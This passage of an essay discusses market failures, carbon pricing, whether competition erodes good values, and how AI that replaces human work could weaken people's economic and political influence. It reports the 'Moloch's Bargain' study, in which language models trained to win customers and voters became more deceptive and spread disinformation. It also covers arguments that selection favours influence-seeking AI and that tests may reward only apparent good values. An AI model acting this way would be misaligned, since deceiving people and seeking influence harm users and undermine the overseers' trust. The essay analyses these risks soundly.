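Climate change combines nearly all of these problems. A tonne of carbon dioxide harms people everywhere who had no part in the sale of the fuel. According to research that Millner and Heal cite, the warming from a burst of emissions is still at about 80% of its peak after a century. Many of the victims will be poor, and most are not yet born.

Economists' standard remedy for carbon emissions is a tax equal to the total damage that one more tonne does to everyone. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put this damage at about $190 a tonne of carbon dioxide with a discount rate of 2%, and at about $340 with a rate of 1.5%. According to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), governments now have 87 pricing policies and put a direct price on just over 29% of the world's emissions, at an average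 of nearly $21 a tonne. That average has doubled in ten years but is still far below most recent estimates of the damage.

Farming is further behind. In June 2025 S&P Global reported that agricultural emissions were not yet priced, though Denmark plans to start taxing livestock emissions in 2030. Animal farming also harms the animals. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and industrial farms keep a large share in crowded sheds or cages because this makes meat and eggs cheaper.

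A carbon price could even make things worse for animals. Beef causes far more emissions per kilogram than chicken, so a carbon price would lead some people to switch from beef to chicken. One cow provides more than a hundred times as much meat as one chicken, so farmers would raise many more animals, mostly in worse conditions. The switch would still count as an improvement if only the interests of buyers, sellers and victims of climate change mattered.

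### Can people repair markets?

Defenders of markets reply that these problems are reasons to repair markets. Taxes can make polluters pay, and regulation can work even better when the damage is severe. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out almost all the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, and companies found substitutes. The European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens from 2012. These measures benefited future people and hens, who have no purchasing power, because enough living people cared about them.

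Governments can also repeal policies that correct market failures. H2 Bulletin reported in *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* that carbon tax revenue fell by 20% in 2025, largely because Canada had dropped its federal fuel charge.

Another remedy is property rights. If somebody owned a river, they could charge factories for polluting it and would have a reason to look after it. The economist Ronald Coase argued that when bargaining costs nothing, the people involved can settle such harms among themselves, whoever holds the rights at first. A factory and a neighbouring laundry might manage this. But Herzog notes that bargaining costs too much when many parties are involved, so the billions of people who emit carbon dioxide cannot reach a settlement with the billions who suffer from it.

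Owners of long-lived assets have reason to care about later buyers. Cowen gives the example of a bottle of wine, which may pass through several owners before anyone drinks it. Each owner keeps it if a later buyer is likely to pay enough, so the wine reaches future drinkers even though they cannot bid today.

Housing prices provide some evidence that markets give weight to the distant future. In Britain and Singapore, buyers can own a home permanently or lease it for a fixed number of years. In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2014), Giglio and colleagues found that 100-year leases sell for at least 10% less than permanent ownership of similar homes. If buyers discounted constant rents at 5% a year, everything after the first century would make up less than 1% of a home's value. Giglio and colleagues infer a rate below 2.6%. At 2.6%, a $1 billion harm in 200 years counts as about $5.9 million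 today, roughly a hundred times as much as at 5%.

This is good evidence that markets can account for the long-term value of things people own. It doesn't apply well to the climate, which nobody owns or can sell to the next generation. Cowen also warns against extending the wine example to deaths and catastrophes, because prices reflect how people trade small amounts and can't be used to compare one whole life with another.

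Perhaps the best reply is that governments also neglect future people and animals, who cannot vote either. Soviet planners faced no pressure from a stock market, yet they diverted rivers to grow cotton and dried up most of the Aral Sea. The International Monetary Fund estimated that governments spent about $1.3 trillion on direct fossil-fuel subsidies in 2022, when energy prices were high. That is about twelve times what carbon pricing raised in 2025. Herzog rightly says that people should compare ordinary markets with ordinary bureaucracies, not a bad example of one with an ideal version of the other. On that comparison, governments are generally no better at caring about the distant future, but they can tax and forbid, which a company in a competitive market cannot do.

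### What advanced AI would strain most

The assumption that no seller has market power is probably the least likely to hold. Herzog notes that digital markets already tend to concentrate, because many services become more useful as more people join them. An advanced AI system may also be very expensive to develop but cheap to copy, which favours whoever already has the best one.

Buyers would also find it harder to stay informed. A seller's AI could know a great deal about each customer, including which arguments work on them, while the customer knows little about the product. People could use their own AI assistants to reduce this disadvantage, but they would have to trust the company that supplied the assistant. If sellers can change what people want, satisfying those wants may no longer be good for them.

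External harms could become much larger. A company whose system might cause a catastrophe keeps the profits if none occurs, but can lose no more than it owns if one does. A lawsuit afterwards could not make it pay for deaths on a huge scale, so a tax or rule would have to take effect before the harm.

Even in better markets, wealth would still determine whose wants count. If most people could no longer earn wages and had little other income, a perfectly efficient economy would produce very little for them.

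Advanced AI might help with missing markets. Software agents could bargain on behalf of millions of people at almost no cost, which would remove much of the difficulty with Coase's solution. A factory could pay each of its neighbours for the noise it makes, at a price each had agreed to. An agent could also bargain on behalf of farm animals or people who will live 200 years from now, but someone alive today would have to fund it.

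## Does competition favour good values in the long run?

Markets give the most weight to whoever has the most money, so over centuries outcomes depend heavily on which people, companies or AI systems accumulate it. The same is true of weapons and territory. Someone can pay for an agent to bargain on behalf of farm animals only while they still have wealth. If competition slowly moves wealth away from people like that, even a market that works perfectly will eventually serve the values of others instead.

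Carlsmith states this worry as a three-step argument. Power wins competitions, power and goodness don't always go together, and so whoever gives up some goodness for more power gains an advantage. He was summarising Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which names uncoordinated competition after Moloch, the biblical god to whom worshippers sacrificed children. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument settles the matter. He asks how much of a handicap goodness is, how well very intelligent beings would cooperate, and where today's economy in particular would go if left alone.

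### What each step needs

The first step is close to true by definition, so it is not very informative until somebody specifies what wins a particular contest. The economist Robin Hanson did this for space settlement in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which imagines settlers who reach a star, build a colony and launch "seeds" towards more distant stars. Hanson argued that if nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled places, only colonists who keep up the highest sustainable average speed will stay near the frontier. After enough generations, an observer could predict what people at the frontier do without knowing what the first settlers wanted, because colonies that stopped for long to pursue other goals would have fallen behind.

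The second step is easy to accept in principle, but it matters only if power and goodness diverge in practice. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways they might. In one, people have become software and hand parts of their thinking to specialised modules, much as a company hands its payroll to a contractor. Each handover makes them more efficient, until nothing in the system is conscious, although it still works and trades. In the other, minds stay conscious but lose whatever doesn't help them compete, such as games, jokes, music and dancing. These activities were probably useful in the past because they were hard to fake. A good dancer is likely to be healthy, as is a peacock with a huge tail. Digital minds may have more efficient ways to prove their quality, in which case dancing would use resources without helping them compete.

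Alexander illustrates the third step with rats on an island. At first there is plenty of food, and some rats make art. The rats multiply until food runs short. One sect gives up art to spend more time foraging and loses slightly fewer members in each generation, until no artists remain. This can happen even if every rat likes art. But it requires that giving up art produces more food, and that competition is tight enough for a small advantage to decide who survives, which is less true of most companies and countries than of the rats.

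Batu El and James Zou tested something like the third step on language models in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. Telling the models to stay truthful did not prevent this. The experiment is decent evidence that models can win more by being less honest, and that ordinary training leads them to do so. It is weaker evidence of what would happen over time, since real customers who discover a lie can stop buying.

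Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, extended the argument to whole populations of AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, a way to pass traits to successors, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems plausibly meet all three conditions, since developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones and drop those that do badly. Hendrycks expects competitive pressure to lead companies and armies to hand more and more decisions to AI, which would favour systems good at gaining influence.

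One could fairly object that people choose which AI systems to copy, so the process resembles dog breeding more than natural selection, and breeding made wolves friendlier. But dog breeders rarely feared, as AI developers may, that a rival would soon put them out of business. Breeders could also see reasonably well what they were getting. Developers who can judge a system only by its behaviour during tests may end up selecting for that behaviour rather than for good values.

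### Why things are not already worse

If the argument were the whole story, competition should have removed most good things long ago. Alexander gives four reasons why it hasn't.

People currently have more resources than they need to survive, so they can make art and be kind without dying out. Cruelty also has physical limits, because a slave owner who doesn't let his slaves eat or sleep gets less work out of them. Companies and politicians have to please customers, workers and voters. And people coordinate through governments, professional codes and disapproval of cheats.

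Alexander thinks technology threatens the first three restraints, which are spare resources, physical limits and the need to please people. If a population can copy itself as fast as it can buy computers, spare resources will not last long. An owner who has to let human workers sleep could run a machine around the clock. To illustrate the third restraint, Alexander imagines a coffee plantation in Ethiopia that must make coffee Americans will buy and offer wages Ethiopians will accept. If a new pesticide harms customers without their knowledge, the plantation has a reason to use it. If a robot picks the coffee, the plantation no longer has a reason to care what the workers want.

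The remaining possibility is coordination, which technology could support by making promises easier to monitor, or undermine by helping those who want to break them. According to Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), whether our descendants strip their surroundings or develop them slowly depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. He notes that living things have so far managed such coordination only locally, within a body or a tribe.

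### Losses that an agreement could prevent

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith complained that Alexander's essay doesn't separate two problems well enough. One is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than they would be under an agreement they could have made.

Alexander gives an example of how individual incentives can leave everyone worse off. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. The waste from one farm costs every farm $1 a month, so with a thousand farms polluting, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone installs one, each farm earns $700. But an owner who installs a filter alone pays $300 and gets back only $1, so nobody installs one.

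All thousand owners would vote for a rule that made filters compulsory. Settlers on Hanson's frontier would likewise support a rule that slowed everyone down if they would all rather travel more slowly and have something left to enjoy. Carlsmith is optimistic about many such cases, because no one wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to trust. He notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could kill everyone, also seems to expect sufficiently rational agents to avoid these traps. An agreement would still need some way to catch cheats, and the parties might have very little time to reach one.

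### When a rival cannot be copied

The other problem would remain even if every possible agreement were in place. Carlsmith explains it using the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values are at no disadvantage because they can copy any rival's way of gaining power. The AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed this assumption in 2019, borrowing its name from game theory. In noughts and crosses, for example, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy themselves.

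Suppose someone who wants a happy universe competes with an AI system that wants only paperclips. Both need energy, factories and defences. The person can do everything the AI does until the end, then make happy lives instead of paperclips. If they start with equal resources, they should finish about equal.

This picture relies on labour being separate from the values that direct it, as with the parent who hires a guard. It assumes that people with good values can get machines as capable as anyone else's. In practice, alignment might take extra resources, but Carlsmith asks what would happen if it took none. Even then, good values might lose because of their content.

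Carlsmith's main example is an agent with power-maximising values, which prize growth and resources for their own sake. He calls such agents "locusts", though he said during the discussion that he regretted the label because it makes them sound like pests. Suppose a settler could reach the next galaxy 1% sooner by burning a whole galaxy for fuel. Settlers who wanted to use the galaxy for happy lives or for paperclips would lose what they were racing for, so they could agree not to burn galaxies. The power-maximiser has no reason to join them, because burning resources to expand is what it wants to do. If attack is easier than defence, it may also build weapons without limit, and everyone nearby will have to arm.

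Carlsmith lists several other ways in which the assumption could fail:

- People with principles may refuse to lie, steal or break promises even when it would help them win.
- The most effective strategy may itself be terrible, for instance because it relies on suffering or tyranny. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, but Carlsmith considers this a small sample of the political systems that could exist.
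- Good values may have something fragile to protect, such as human bodies, which an enemy can threaten.
- It takes effort to make sure that successors share one's values. An agent that doesn't care what its successors want saves the expense.
- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others, whatever their merits.
- Reckless agents may get ahead of those who stop to think, even if the reckless would be horrified by their own plans on reflection.

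These are possibilities, and Carlsmith admits to cheating a little, because he gets to choose the rival. Plenty of bad agents also have rules, loved ones or soft targets. Competitiveness probably depends on the setting rather than following a single ranking. As he says, a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. Goodness loses only if a rival with the right advantages exists and meets good agents where those advantages count.

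A rival that wants money for its own sake may not be hard to produce. People who begin by wanting money for their families sometimes end up wanting it for itself. If that change makes them better at getting money, competition will favour them. Carlsmith thinks there is a steady pressure in this direction, and Nick Land welcomes the outcome it leads to.

### What two points a year can do

Even small differences in spending add up to large differences in wealth over time. Take two owners who start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other reinvests 8 percentage points and spends 2 on something they value, such as caring for the sick. With continuous compounding, the spender's share of their combined wealth after t years is 1/(1 + e^(0.02t)).

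| Years | Spender's share | Spender's wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 50 | 27% | 55 times |
| 100 | 12% | 3,000 times |
| 200 | 1.8% | 9 million times |
| 300 | 0.25% | 26 billion times |

No economy could return 10% for three centuries, but the shares depend only on the gap between the two growth rates. The shares would be the same if one owner's wealth grew at 3% and the other's at 1%.

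The loss of share looks much less serious in light of the last column: after a century the spender is 3,000 times richer and can help vastly more people. If the aim is to care for a fixed number of patients, it hardly matters that someone else is even richer. Share matters when the two owners want the same scarce thing, such as land, or when the richer one can use their wealth to overrule the other. It also matters a great deal to someone who wants as much of the universe as possible to contain happy lives.

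Now suppose that the second owner also saves everything, and that growth stops after 300 years because nothing is left to claim. The second owner then holds half of the total and can spend it all on what they value. That is about 400 times as much as the steady spender would hold by then. The steady spender's total spending over the 300 years would equal only about a quarter of their final wealth.

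This plan has three weaknesses. First, the sick people who needed help in the first 300 years never get it. Second, the plan works only if the competition ends or the saver's property is safe. If growth continues and the saver starts spending 2 points a year in year 300, their share will fall to 12% by year 400. Third, the managers must stick to the original purpose. If there is a 1% chance each year that they permanently abandon it, the chance that it survives 300 years is about 5%. The expected share devoted to the purpose is then about 2.5%, which is still ten times what the steady spender holds, but in about 95% of cases the plan would achieve nothing.

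In a race to settle space, those who save resources for later might fall only slightly behind. Suppose that carrying instructions for how to use a galaxy later slows a probe by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years, the probe will be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is trivial next to the variation in distances between stars. The race also has an end, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. So a patient settler could race as hard as anyone and use the galaxies later, unless winning required consuming them.

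The number of generations also affects how much a small advantage matters. A 1% advantage per generation makes a group about 10% larger relative to its rivals after ten generations, but about 21,000 times larger after a thousand. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's settlers make many short hops, which gives selection many generations to act. If probes travel directly to distant galaxies, there are few generations and selection has much less effect.

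### Which investors survive

Economists have studied a similar question about financial markets, where the old claim was that foolish investors lose their money to sensible ones. Lawrence Blume and David Easley's *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992) examines when this is true for investors who all save at the same rate and differ only in what they buy. Those who maximise the expected growth rate of their wealth take over the market. An investor with accurate beliefs who prefers more or less risk than this strategy requires can lose to one whose beliefs are wrong.

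*If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) models investors who choose how much to save. If markets are complete and total output stays within fixed limits, which investors survive in the market depends on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk.

Suppose Clara and Ben agree on the odds of everything, but Clara gives next year's wellbeing 98% as much weight as this year's, and Ben gives it 96%. They face the same prices, and each spreads their spending over time in the way that makes them best off. The value of an extra dollar to Ben, divided by its value to Clara, then rises by about 2% a year (0.98 divided by 0.96). Because output is limited, Clara can never become so rich that an extra dollar is worth nothing to her, so the ratio can keep rising only if Ben keeps getting poorer. If they start out spending the same amount, and doubling one's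 spending is always worth the same, Ben spends about 13% as much as Clara after a century.

Mistaken beliefs have a similar effect. An investor who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time, and so bets 60% of their wealth on heads and 40% on tails once a year, falls behind a well-informed investor about as fast as Ben falls behind Clara.

These results give people with good values some reason for hope. The market doesn't reward selfishness as such, since Ben falls behind whether he spends his money on yachts or on hospitals. People who care about future generations as much as their own should be unusually patient, so they would do well if they invested. But good people will often think that somebody has to help people now, and anyone who spends money on that falls behind those who invest.

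When markets are incomplete, investors with wrong beliefs can drive out those with correct ones, for example because they are too optimistic about returns and therefore save more. Hongjun Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) models a growing economy in which investors whose wants are quickly satisfied also tend to lose wealth share, because they expect to be richer later and see less reason to save. Most people are like this, since a second house means less to them than the first. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible does not value extra paperclips less as it gets more of them. All of these models also assume that everyone pays their debts and nobody steals, so they cannot show who wins when contracts are no longer enforced.

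### Is goodness a handicap?

Many people think the argument underrates kindness. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, suggests that niceness can triumph if people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. In the fish farm example, a filter costs its owner $300 a month, saves the owner $1 and saves the other 999 farms $999 between them. An owner who values other people's money at 5% of their own would count a benefit of about $51, which is less than the $300 cost. They would need to value it at about 30% for the filter to be worth buying. If the lake had 10,000 farms and each still saved $1, 5% would be enough.

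A little kindness can solve some of these problems, especially when each act harms a great many people. But competition still favours selfish owners. An owner who installs a filter out of kindness earns $299 a month less than they would without it, while selfish neighbours get the cleaner water for free. Over time the selfish farms can buy out the kind ones, so kindness survives competition only if others reward it or punish selfishness.

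Competition often favours good values. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs for a tournament. The programs repeatedly played each other at a game in which a player gains by cheating in any single round, but both players do better if they cooperate. The winner was "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. None of the top eight programs was ever the first to cheat. Tit for tat can't outscore any single opponent, but it won the tournament by scoring well with all the programs that cooperated.

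This is evidence that decency can be effective among equals who meet often, but it is less reassuring for anyone who cannot retaliate. A program that could never punish cheats would have done badly, and people without work, money or weapons would be in much the same position. Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms that made humans cooperate may not lead AI systems to cooperate with people. Carlsmith grants that a very competitive world might contain cooperation, but doubts that its members would be kind to the weak.

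Other good things might survive because they are useful or unavoidable. Power-maximisers would have to build spaceships and solve new problems to cross space, so they would keep learning. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself and the world. If it does, competition couldn't remove it without also removing intelligence, and Bostrom's first scenario would be impossible. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, and he points out that missiles are effective without being especially beautiful. He also thinks such a world might be varied and always changing, a bit like nature. But nature contains a great deal of fear and hunger, so the comparison isn't entirely reassuring. Even if we were certain that the winners were conscious, they might be suffering.

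Settled territory may also be easy to defend. A commenter on the talk gave this about an 80% chance, because things in space are far apart and an attacker would need to send much more than the defender has to keep. On that view, leaving power-maximisers alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. That average mostly reflects a large chance of losing almost nothing and a smaller chance of losing almost everything. The commenter accepted that serious precautions would be necessary if defence turned out to be hard, or until people knew whether it was. He also thought two other dangers might be comparably bad: a physical process that could let a small group destroy everything, and a race to launch probes before anyone had time to reflect.

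The 80% figure is one person's guess about a kind of warfare nobody has seen. Carlsmith said that people often tell him they are confident about this, and that their confidence surprises him. Easy defence would also protect only what people already hold, so it would not help those who lost their share before the settlement began.

### Limiting competition

Carlsmith's case for limiting competition applies above all to power-maximising values. He thinks completely unrestrained competition might turn out all right, but that the chance of a very bad outcome is too high to go ahead with it. The limits he discusses include bans on creating agents with power-maximising values, and caps on settling space, reproduction, new technology and military power. He compares these limits to Cronus eating his children so that they could not overthrow him.

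Carlsmith is just as worried about the restraints. A body able to impose them could become a tyranny, or it could simply be incompetent and halt exploration and learning. People who propose restraints tend to imagine their favourite version, which they may not get. When an audience member said his conclusion sounded much like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, Carlsmith agreed that he was not departing far from it.

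He gave the talk before leaving Open Philanthropy. In late 2025 he joined Anthropic, which is competing to build advanced AI, so he now has a stake in the kind of competition he described.

If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, a ban on power-maximisers would also be hard to enforce. Suppose a patient altruist's best plan is to save everything for 300 years and compete as hard as possible in the meantime. During that time, the altruist will look exactly like someone who only wants to grow. Enforcers would have to either inspect values directly, which nobody can yet do reliably with people or AI systems, or limit how fast everyone grows.

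## Would institutions serve people whose work is no longer needed?

Most people have no large fortune to invest and rely on doing work that others need. Being needed gives them more than a wage, because employers who depend on skilled staff have a reason to treat them well, and governments that rely on taxes from workers have a reason to keep them healthy and educated. Several writers argue that this explains much of why modern institutions serve ordinary people. If they are right, advanced AI that replaces human work could weaken that incentive even if every law and election stayed in place.

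### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They call a social system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they think the economy, culture and the state are all fairly well aligned today. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but also without trying, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues consider the unintended influence more important, and easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

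In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People have money to spend because somebody needs their work, so companies mostly produce what people want. Earlier machines left workers other tasks to move on to. If AI takes over nearly all tasks, money will stop flowing to workers, and production will no longer follow their wants. Companies that insist on human oversight of every investment will lose to companies that let faster AI systems decide. A student who thinks AI will soon do a job already has less reason to spend years learning it.

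People might remain rich while this happened. They could live on dividends in a booming economy that mostly built computing capacity for purposes unrelated to them. In the worse case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy, and they would struggle to afford food.

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas that compete to spread. Harmful ideas have always spread, but they needed living people to hold them, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and read, so an idea could spread because machines pass it on easily. The paper's example is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can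 now slip into the persona after a few lines of prompting. This only faintly resembles a culture run by machines, because people did most of the spreading, out of fascination with Sydney.

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices, fight wars and obey most laws voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence made states more responsive to their populations. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on workers, and machines could replace soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Laws might also become so complicated that nobody could follow them without help from AI.

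One system can keep another in line, as when governments regulate markets, but the influence can also run the other way. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway politicians and public opinion, and a company that grows rich by replacing workers could do the same. Fixing one system can also move the problem to another. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend for their living on a state that no longer relies on them for revenue, and they are secure only as long as the government continues to treat them well.

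None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone, and Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. But their argument needs most of a series of plausible mechanisms to operate for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose influence. That is a large assumption, because people who see their incomes falling can vote, strike or riot while employers still need many of them, and their reaction might stop the process halfway.

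Others think the scenario is too mild. One online commenter on *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays with a similar argument, replied that an AI able to run the whole economy could already get rid of us, so lost jobs are the wrong thing to worry about. This is right if nobody can control such systems, but if somebody can, it still matters whom the systems serve.

### States that live on oil

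In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI with oil. They argue that powerful organisations care about people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power. A government that taxes its citizens gains when they earn more, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. A technology company that is short of engineers offers them high salaries, free meals and a laundry service. Drago has an interest in the argument, since his company wants to build the kind of AI the essays recommend.

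A government that lives on oil income has much less reason to serve its people. It needs only enough workers and roads to get the oil to a port. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, because it lives on rents from a resource instead of taxes on its people. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have a stronger effect than income from oil. Oil states still need people for their armies and offices. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives even a selfish ruler some reason to develop other industries.

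The US government still seems to get most of its revenue from labour. According to the US Treasury, the federal government raised about $4.9 trillion in fiscal year 2024, with 49% from personal income taxes, 35% from payroll taxes and 11% from corporate income taxes. Wages make up roughly two-thirds of the income reported on personal returns. If they account for a similar share of personal income tax, then labour supplies about two-thirds of federal revenue, including payroll taxes. According to Drago and Laine, oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They suggest watching for the point at which ordinary countries' revenue starts to resemble that of oil states.

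Drago and Laine reject the obvious objection that companies would have nobody to sell to if nobody earned wages. They argue that companies can trade with one another and with governments, and that rich owners will have expensive projects, such as settling Mars. This seems right as economics, because production needs buyers with money but doesn't need many of them. Oil states avoid the problem by selling to foreigners instead.

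Resource income doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The comparison is a little unfair, because Equatorial Guinea produced hardly any oil until the 1990s.

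Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they are afraid of revolt, and the sultan of Oman did face an armed rebellion in his first years. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would make a ruler with advanced AI share, because he could spot a revolt early and put it down with drones. They also note that a ruler who has bought off his people can go back to repression later.

### Does oil hold back democracy?

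The analogy is weak if oil doesn't damage politics, and researchers have argued for years about whether it does. Oil states might be undemocratic for some other reason, such as their history or their neighbours. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, addressed this by comparing countries with their own past, using data going back as far as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and some of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

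In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. For most of the period, countries produced very little oil. No country produced as much as $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until governments took over their countries' oil industries in the 1970s. One estimate that Andersen and Ross cite puts governments' share of the profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974.

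Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, or five times the rate if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers. Haber and Menaldo had seen oil states become slightly more democratic over time and concluded that oil did not harm democracy. But other countries became much more democratic in the same years, so comparing oil states only with their own past hides oil's effect.

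I think most readers of the two papers would agree that Andersen and Ross make the stronger case, though the effect they measure is modest.

An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by an estimated 4.7 points out of 100 over five years with one choice of dates, and by only one point with another. The effect on autocracies is probably larger, because the model also includes democracies, where oil seems to matter less.

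*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reports a meta-analysis of 29 studies that found oil has a robust negative effect on democracy. Oil mostly helps autocracies survive, and there is less evidence that it destroys democracies. Researchers disagree about why. Low taxes may make citizens less demanding, or rulers may use oil money to buy support. Most other minerals don't show the same pattern, which is hard to explain if the cause is government income that doesn't come from taxpayers.

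Norway is the usual example of a country that avoided the problem. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. By early 2025 its oil fund held over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. Botswana is a more surprising case, because it was one of the poorest countries in the world at independence in 1966 and discovered diamonds a year later. It has held competitive elections ever since, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed since independence. But it is also one of the most unequal countries, and diamond mining employs few people.

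Both cases suggest that institutions built beforehand can survive large resource revenues. But neither country stopped needing its people. Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and Botswana's wealth came from diamonds, while Ross's concern is petroleum. Kuwait comes closer to not needing its citizens' work, since foreigners do most of the private-sector work and citizens live comfortably on oil money, often through government jobs. In 2024 Kuwaitis kept their incomes but lost their main say in how the country is run when the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution.

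The history of oil also suggests a risk in sharing the gains from AI. Oil began to help keep autocrats in power once governments, instead of foreign companies, collected the profits. Private companies collect the profits from AI today. To support people without work, a government would have to take a large part of those profits, which would put it in the position of the oil states after the 1970s. If oil is a good guide, the risk would be smaller for existing democracies than for autocracies.

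### What happens to wages and profits

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel use hammers to explain why machines have mostly raised wages. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers become plentiful, each one earns its owner less and hands become more valuable. This helps explain why capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%, even though the rich save more than the poor. A robot that can do everything a worker does needs no worker to operate it, so owners could keep adding robots without making workers more valuable.

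A standard formula shows how much depends on how easily machines replace workers. Let output be (0.4K^r + 0.6L^r)^(1/r), where K is the quantity of machines, L is the quantity of labour and r = 1 − 1/σ. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures that ease. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, companies use σ% more machines per worker. Suppose output starts at 100, with 60 going to workers, and the number of machines then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same.

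| σ | Output | Total wages | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 166 | 164 | 1% |
| 1 | 631 | 379 | 40% |
| 2 | 2,116 | 276 | 87% |
| Perfect substitutes | 4,060 | 60 | 99% |

In the last row, full automation in its simplest form, output rises about fortyfold and workers gain nothing. In the row for σ = 2, workers' share falls to 13% but their wages more than quadruple, so a smaller share need not mean lower pay. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that, at least in the US, capital has not been a good substitute for labour. They expect AI to change that.

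The formula leaves out how machines gradually learn to do more. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh divide work into tasks, from simple to complex, and let machines take over harder ones over time. Each advance pushes workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. Investment in more machines makes those tasks more valuable, which raises wages. If automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. If machines eventually do everything, wages collapse, and they can do so before the last task is automated because too many people are competing for too little work. In one scenario, automation stalls, and wages fall sharply and later recover.

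Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which computers take over all the work that would otherwise hold back growth, while people may keep some of the rest. In the model, a worker's pay approaches the cost of the computing that could do the same job, even if the economy grows to a hundred times its current size. Labour's share of income therefore approaches zero even if wages don't fall.

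### Evidence from the job market

The best-known evidence of harm so far concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% compared with less exposed jobs, even after accounting for company-wide shocks. This fits Drago and Laine's prediction that companies would stop hiring beginners before they dismissed anyone.

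In the same occupations, however, employment of more experienced workers was stable or growing. In 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers in exposed occupations in Denmark to official records and found that chatbots had barely changed earnings or hours for workers of any age, although their data predate the most capable systems. Weak hiring among the young could also have other causes, since technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and interest rates then rose.

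A healthy job market would not refute the pessimists either. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for years and then collapse, so optimists and pessimists may expect similar figures until quite late. A sustained fall in labour's share of income across the economy would be stronger evidence than a change in hiring for a few occupations.

### Taxing capital

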